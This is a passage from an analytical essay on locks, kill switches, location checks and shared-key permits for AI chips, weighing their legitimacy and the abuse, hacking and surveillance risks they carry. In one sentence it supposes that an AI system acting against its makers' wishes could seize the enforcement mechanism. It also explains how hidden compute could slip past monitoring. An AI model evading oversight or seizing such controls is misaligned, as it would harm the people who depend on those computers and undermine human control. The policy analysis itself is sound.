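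A fairer test is whether the government imposing the lock would accept the same lock from someone else. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that American officials would be outraged if foreign governments put similar controls on products used in the United States. European officials have a similar worry about America. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission as wanting to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes American power to track and disable chips as an "enormous transfer of power" to one country.

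A lock on foreign chips alone resembles the worst outcome for A in the table, in which A holds back and B remains free to race. Vipra adds that other countries would have no way to check that the United States wasn't making unrestricted chips for itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that an international agreement would need monitoring of chip factories for this reason. But in their sketch of how the technology might spread, governments first require it in certain data centres, for instance in countries that the United States trusts less with its chips, and international control comes only later. Importers would then have to accept locks that apply only to them and hope that a mutual agreement follows.

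A law can be legitimate without every individual's consent. Hauliers didn't each agree to speed limiters, but they could vote against the politicians who required them. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia doesn't have that kind of influence over American chip rules, as an American cloud company does, so the objection from consent is strongest against locks on exported chips.

### Nvidia's distinction and a reply

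Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the user should be in control. It accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those that let owners find or wipe a lost phone. It rejects kill switches built into chips, comparing them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks pass Nvidia's own test. According to the fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a software update could add the checks to existing chips, and the owner would control the software, which wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing or stop them from working. Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

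This answers the parking-brake comparison well, because a location check can't stop the chip from working, but it is weaker on user control. The Action Fund leaves out the word "optional" when it quotes Nvidia's sentence about software features. A company that must prove where its chips are can't turn off the check unless the government accepts an inspection or some other proof instead. A compulsory location check therefore fails Nvidia's test on user choice, even though it passes on kill switches.

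Nvidia's tracking software now fails that part too, at least for the foreign neoclouds that will have to use it. Faisal notes that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia might say that a supplier's terms of business are different from a government order. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to check locations, but warns that a mandate would make American technology look government-controlled. The difference probably matters more to Nvidia than to a customer who has to run the software either way.

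Bill Foster, the Act's Democratic co-sponsor, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check that the licence is valid before a chip can connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

### How far the comparison with DRM goes

Film studios and booksellers use DRM to protect revenue, whereas supporters of chip controls want to protect the public. Publishers asked for DRM, but the chip industry's trade association opposed compulsory tracking, which is some evidence that the purposes differ. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, and argues that chip companies profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. A lock that costs the seller money is less suspicious than one that earns it money. But governments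 can have commercial motives too, and Vipra accuses the United States of mixing national security with industrial policy.

The owners of AI chips also differ from the owners of e-books. Alexander gives the price of one H100 as $40,000, so its buyer is far more likely to be a company than an individual. Large companies can hire lawyers and lobbyists, and restricting their training runs doesn't interfere with anyone's private reading. This makes the objection from personal freedom much weaker, but only while the rules are limited to data centres. Under Plan A, redesigned consumer chips might become necessary if production of consumer hardware was on course to reach about twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. To their owners, a lock on those chips would be very close to DRM, and the objection would be much stronger.

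The biggest difference concerns the right to remove the lock. In *US Trade Dominance Will Soon Begin to Crack*, Doctorow urges countries to repeal their anti-circumvention laws. Owners could then legally remove DRM, and piracy would still be punishable under copyright law. A government could try the same with chips, letting owners remove the locks but punishing dangerous training.

For ordinary offences that might be enough. It would not work for the two developers, because a legal right to remove the lock would have the same effect as a key. Each would expect the other to remove the lock, so both would race again. Current proposals would discourage removal. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025 would have made exporters report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Section 1201 might not cover a lock that controls a chip's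 circuits rather than a copyrighted work, but a government could still forbid its removal under export law.

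## Can whoever holds the key to AI chips be trusted with it?

Even a well-justified lock on AI chips could do harm. The keyholder might abuse the lock or lose control of it, and a later government might extend it to ordinary computers.

### Apple's lock and China's request

Doctorow's best evidence of abuse comes from Apple's block on unapproved iPhone apps. In his 2022 essay on Palladium, he says he picked Apple because it has a talented security team and practically unlimited money, so it ought to run such a lock as well as anyone. By his account, Apple used the lock to keep rival app stores off its devices. When the Chinese government banned virtual private networks, which hide a person's internet activity from the state, Apple removed all the working ones from its Chinese App Store.

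The Chinese case matters more for AI chips, because nobody had to steal or break anything. Apple had made itself the only company that could decide what an iPhone would run, so the government only had to pressure Apple. If customers had been free to install any program, officials would have had to pursue them one by one. The case is an example of function creep, the spread of a power or technology beyond its original purpose.

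A US regulator that issued permits for AI chips wouldn't have to give in to Beijing, but a later American government would inherit the permits. A former adviser on US chip export controls fears that strict control of computing could create a permanently authoritarian society, especially while democracies are weakening. The adviser accepts some export controls and checks on buyers, and objects mainly to controlling how people use the chips. Officials can track uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity it generates, but AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to block dangerous uses without intruding on the rest, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

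Researchers who favour governing AI through its chips concede much of this. Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that remote enforcement has "significant downsides" and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They warn that governments could use control of computing to entrench authoritarian rule, and that companies could use the regulator against their competitors. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might also take over the mechanism and disable computers that people depend on.

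Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that power will concentrate anyway if nobody intervenes, because one AI company will probably win the race and then merge with its government or fight it. Plan A would make companies publish their research so that others could catch up. Its planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. But Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. This is a serious weakness, because the chip lock would work without the rest of the plan.

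Governments can already stop some AI work without a lock. Alexander notes that in 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model because it feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism. Anthropic, an American company, complied. A lock would let a government also stop foreign chip owners, and any owner who would rather challenge an order in court before obeying it.

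### Sharing the key

One safeguard is to divide the key. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a large training run could require signatures from several parties, and compare this to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person. The cryptography for joint signatures already exists. Deciding how many signatures to require is harder, because a number that guards against one kind of abuse makes another kind easier.

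Suppose thirty governments hold keys, and a chip runs only while it has a permit that enough of them have signed.

| Signatures needed | Governments needed to approve a dangerous run | Governments needed to stop a chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve something reckless but easier to shut down an innocent owner. Plan A is like the bottom row, since either government can stop the chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that a veto gives each holder "enormous power", and that vetoes have often blocked useful projects in other fields.

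Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Chips could then keep running until enough keyholders agreed to stop them. That would protect owners better, but the order to stop might never reach a smuggled chip. It seems hard to design a lock that catches smugglers without making honest owners depend on the keyholders' continued goodwill. As a partial remedy, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

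The rules can also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues would confine controls to very large amounts of computing and to harms too great for anyone to compensate afterwards. They also want yearly reviews, protection for whistleblowers and a right to challenge decisions in court. These limits are sensible, but most of them would exist only in law, so a government could repeal them quickly while the locks remained in the chips.

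Privacy-preserving checks partly address the former adviser's worry about intrusion. Ideally, a regulator would learn only whether a data centre had followed the rules. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how this might work with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look into. The chip could use remote attestation to prove that every request to an AI model passed through a safety filter, without showing anyone the conversations. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres without letting confidential data leave the building.

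These checks are much better at confirming what a company has declared than at finding what it has left out. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that hides 1% of its computing. At 10^17 operations a second, the hidden part would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty. An inspector who accounted for 99% of the work could therefore miss a forbidden training run.

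### Would ordinary computers be next?

If people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, locks on data-centre chips wouldn't be enough, and governments might want locks on laptops too. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from the rules as far as possible. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules limited to them would leave almost every computer unaffected.

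Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, also begins with AI chips. Its planners estimate that training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without them would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers today. Alexander doubts that even the Chinese government could secretly use that many devices. He adds that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

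But that share won't stay the same, because better algorithms each year reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it to a tenth, an equally capable model would take 0.5 to 1% of today's devices. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training across many sites, including on volunteers' computers, could make AI projects harder to detect and shut down. One project that anyone could join has trained a model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the model performs about as well as centrally trained ones with similar computing budgets.

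If production of consumer hardware was on course to double, governments under Plan A could rely on redesigned chips that couldn't train AI. They could instead cap sales of ordinary chips and let companies trade the right to make them, which would work like a tax on buyers. Or they could do both and limit only the chips without the new design. Alexander says nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence for one. He thinks buyers might pay a tax until the redesigned chips were ready.

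According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners also hope to achieve the agreement's aims before anyone can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. After that, a few hidden supercomputers would be enough to cheat, and preventing it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The planners deserve credit for seeing this, but a government that missed the deadline would still be strongly tempted to use such interventions.

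Many of Alexander's readers were unconvinced. One, who builds powerful home computers from old server parts, opposed any limit on what a person can run from an ordinary wall socket. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below the legal limit, these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would then widen the rules until they covered almost everything. Defenders answered that AI chips are measurably different from gaming chips, and that laws routinely set limits that are arbitrary but workable.

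The difference may be smaller than the defenders think. Someone who helped draft a proposed AI treaty says that Nvidia's desktop processors for AI are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures. By the same estimate, the best consumer chips are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. The drafter expects the desktop processors to count as AI chips under the treaty.

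Other readers doubted that anyone could make the redesigned chips. AI training and computer graphics both consist mostly of additions and multiplications. A chip that couldn't do this arithmetic would be useless, so one reader argued that a chip that blocked it only for AI would have to monitor how its owner used it. Doctorow makes the same objection to computers that can run a program but are built to block it.

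However, a chip only has to be slow at training AI, not incapable of it. Doctorow's point about forbidden programs concerns what a computer can do with enough time and memory, and AI companies don't have unlimited time. Suppose a training run takes 100 days on AI chips, and a redesigned chip is 100 times slower at this kind of work. The same number of redesigned chips would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Their owners could still run any program they liked, and the chips wouldn't have to detect which programs train AI.

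The hard part is slowing down AI training without slowing down everything else. Limiting the connections between chips is probably the best way to do this. The largest training runs depend on chips constantly exchanging data, whereas a gamer gains nothing from linking large numbers of them, as Sastry and colleagues point out. But newer training methods need far less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that cut it by a factor of about 100, and rates connection limits built into chips as speculative.

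So engineers could probably make a consumer chip bad at large training runs without policing its owner, but only while those runs depend on fast connections. After that, governments might have to choose between taxing powerful computers and requiring those computers to inspect their owners' programs. A tax would be unpopular, but Doctorow's law gives no reason to object to it, because the buyer would still control the machine.

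### A weak point in every chip

Nvidia's main argument against built-in off-switches is that they would help hackers. Chips of the same model have the same circuits, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all. If owners can't inspect the mechanism, fewer honest people will find the flaw, and as with Palladium, nobody may be able to repair it. Doctorow calls such devices "break-once, break-everywhere, break-forever", and says that eight years' worth of Apple's secure processors had flaws that nobody could patch. Allowing updates would let a manufacturer fix such a flaw, but an attacker who gained control of the updates could add a new one.

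The damage someone could do with a stolen key would depend on the design. If chips obeyed a remote "off" command, anyone who gained control of the command could shut down data centres at once. Expiring permits are safer because someone who stole the signing key could use it to keep forbidden chips running, but not to shut down anyone else's. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to stop the regulator from issuing new permits until the old ones expired, which would take days in Petrie's design.

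Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency developed this encryption chip, and the US government introduced it in 1993. The chip scrambled telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key so that investigators could listen in. Nvidia says researchers found flaws that could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system.

Clipper's best-known flaw, demonstrated by the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it. The flaw didn't endanger callers, so it is better evidence that owners will get around a lock than that hackers will exploit one. Clipper also had a form of shared key, with two agencies each holding half, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the split gave little protection against a president who wanted to abuse it. Nvidia's claim that the back door destroyed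 customers' confidence has better support, as few people bought the product.

AI chips have already drawn the same distrust. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator met with Nvidia about "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail. Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors or kill switches.

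The accusation may well have been a negotiating tactic. But a buyer can't easily check that a chip with 80 billion transistors has no hidden switch, so Nvidia could do little except deny the accusation. If the United States required off-switches, Nvidia could no longer make that denial, and foreign buyers would have to decide whether to trust the American government.

### Open designs and signs of tampering

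The best reply to these worries is to make the mechanism public. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebook laptops, already use open designs. Gloria Z still considers the difficulty of inspecting hardware the biggest problem for this kind of monitoring. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The checks also depend on the few manufacturers that create the chips' secret keys, and a dishonest one could vouch for false reports.

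Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways rival countries could trust the same device. The countries could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, or each contribute overlapping parts. In the third case, all data might pass through two processors, one from each side, and the device would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. Neither side would need to trust the other's processor. A third country could also trust the device, as long as it didn't think the two sides were colluding.

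The extra overhead might be acceptable, since Aarne and Petrie think security overhead could rise from, say, 5% to 10% without ruining the proposal. But either side could presumably stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so this arrangement also gives each side a veto. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, or several nested enclosures.

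No enclosure will keep out every government laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, because even a powerful state would struggle to modify thousands of chips individually. The enclosure only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find if a government cheats. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly detects violations but can't switch off a country's reactors. This approach would threaten owners less than a remote off-switch, but it depends on countries letting inspectors in. It also works less well against a back door added at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from governments.

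Most of these safeguards are still far from ready. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including the following.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now |
| Checking location with software | Near term |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile government | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
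| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative, with no prototype |

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. They expect that governments will be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, that point would come between about 2032 and the end of 2034. Alexander expects monitoring equipment for Plan A's data centres to take only one or two years, but he says governments might have to begin with "cruder kill switches" if the joint controls weren't ready. Petrie's firmware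 lock, which needs only one regulator's signature, could reach existing chips within a year. In an emergency, governments would probably use whichever lock they could get first, and owners might wait years for the safeguards.
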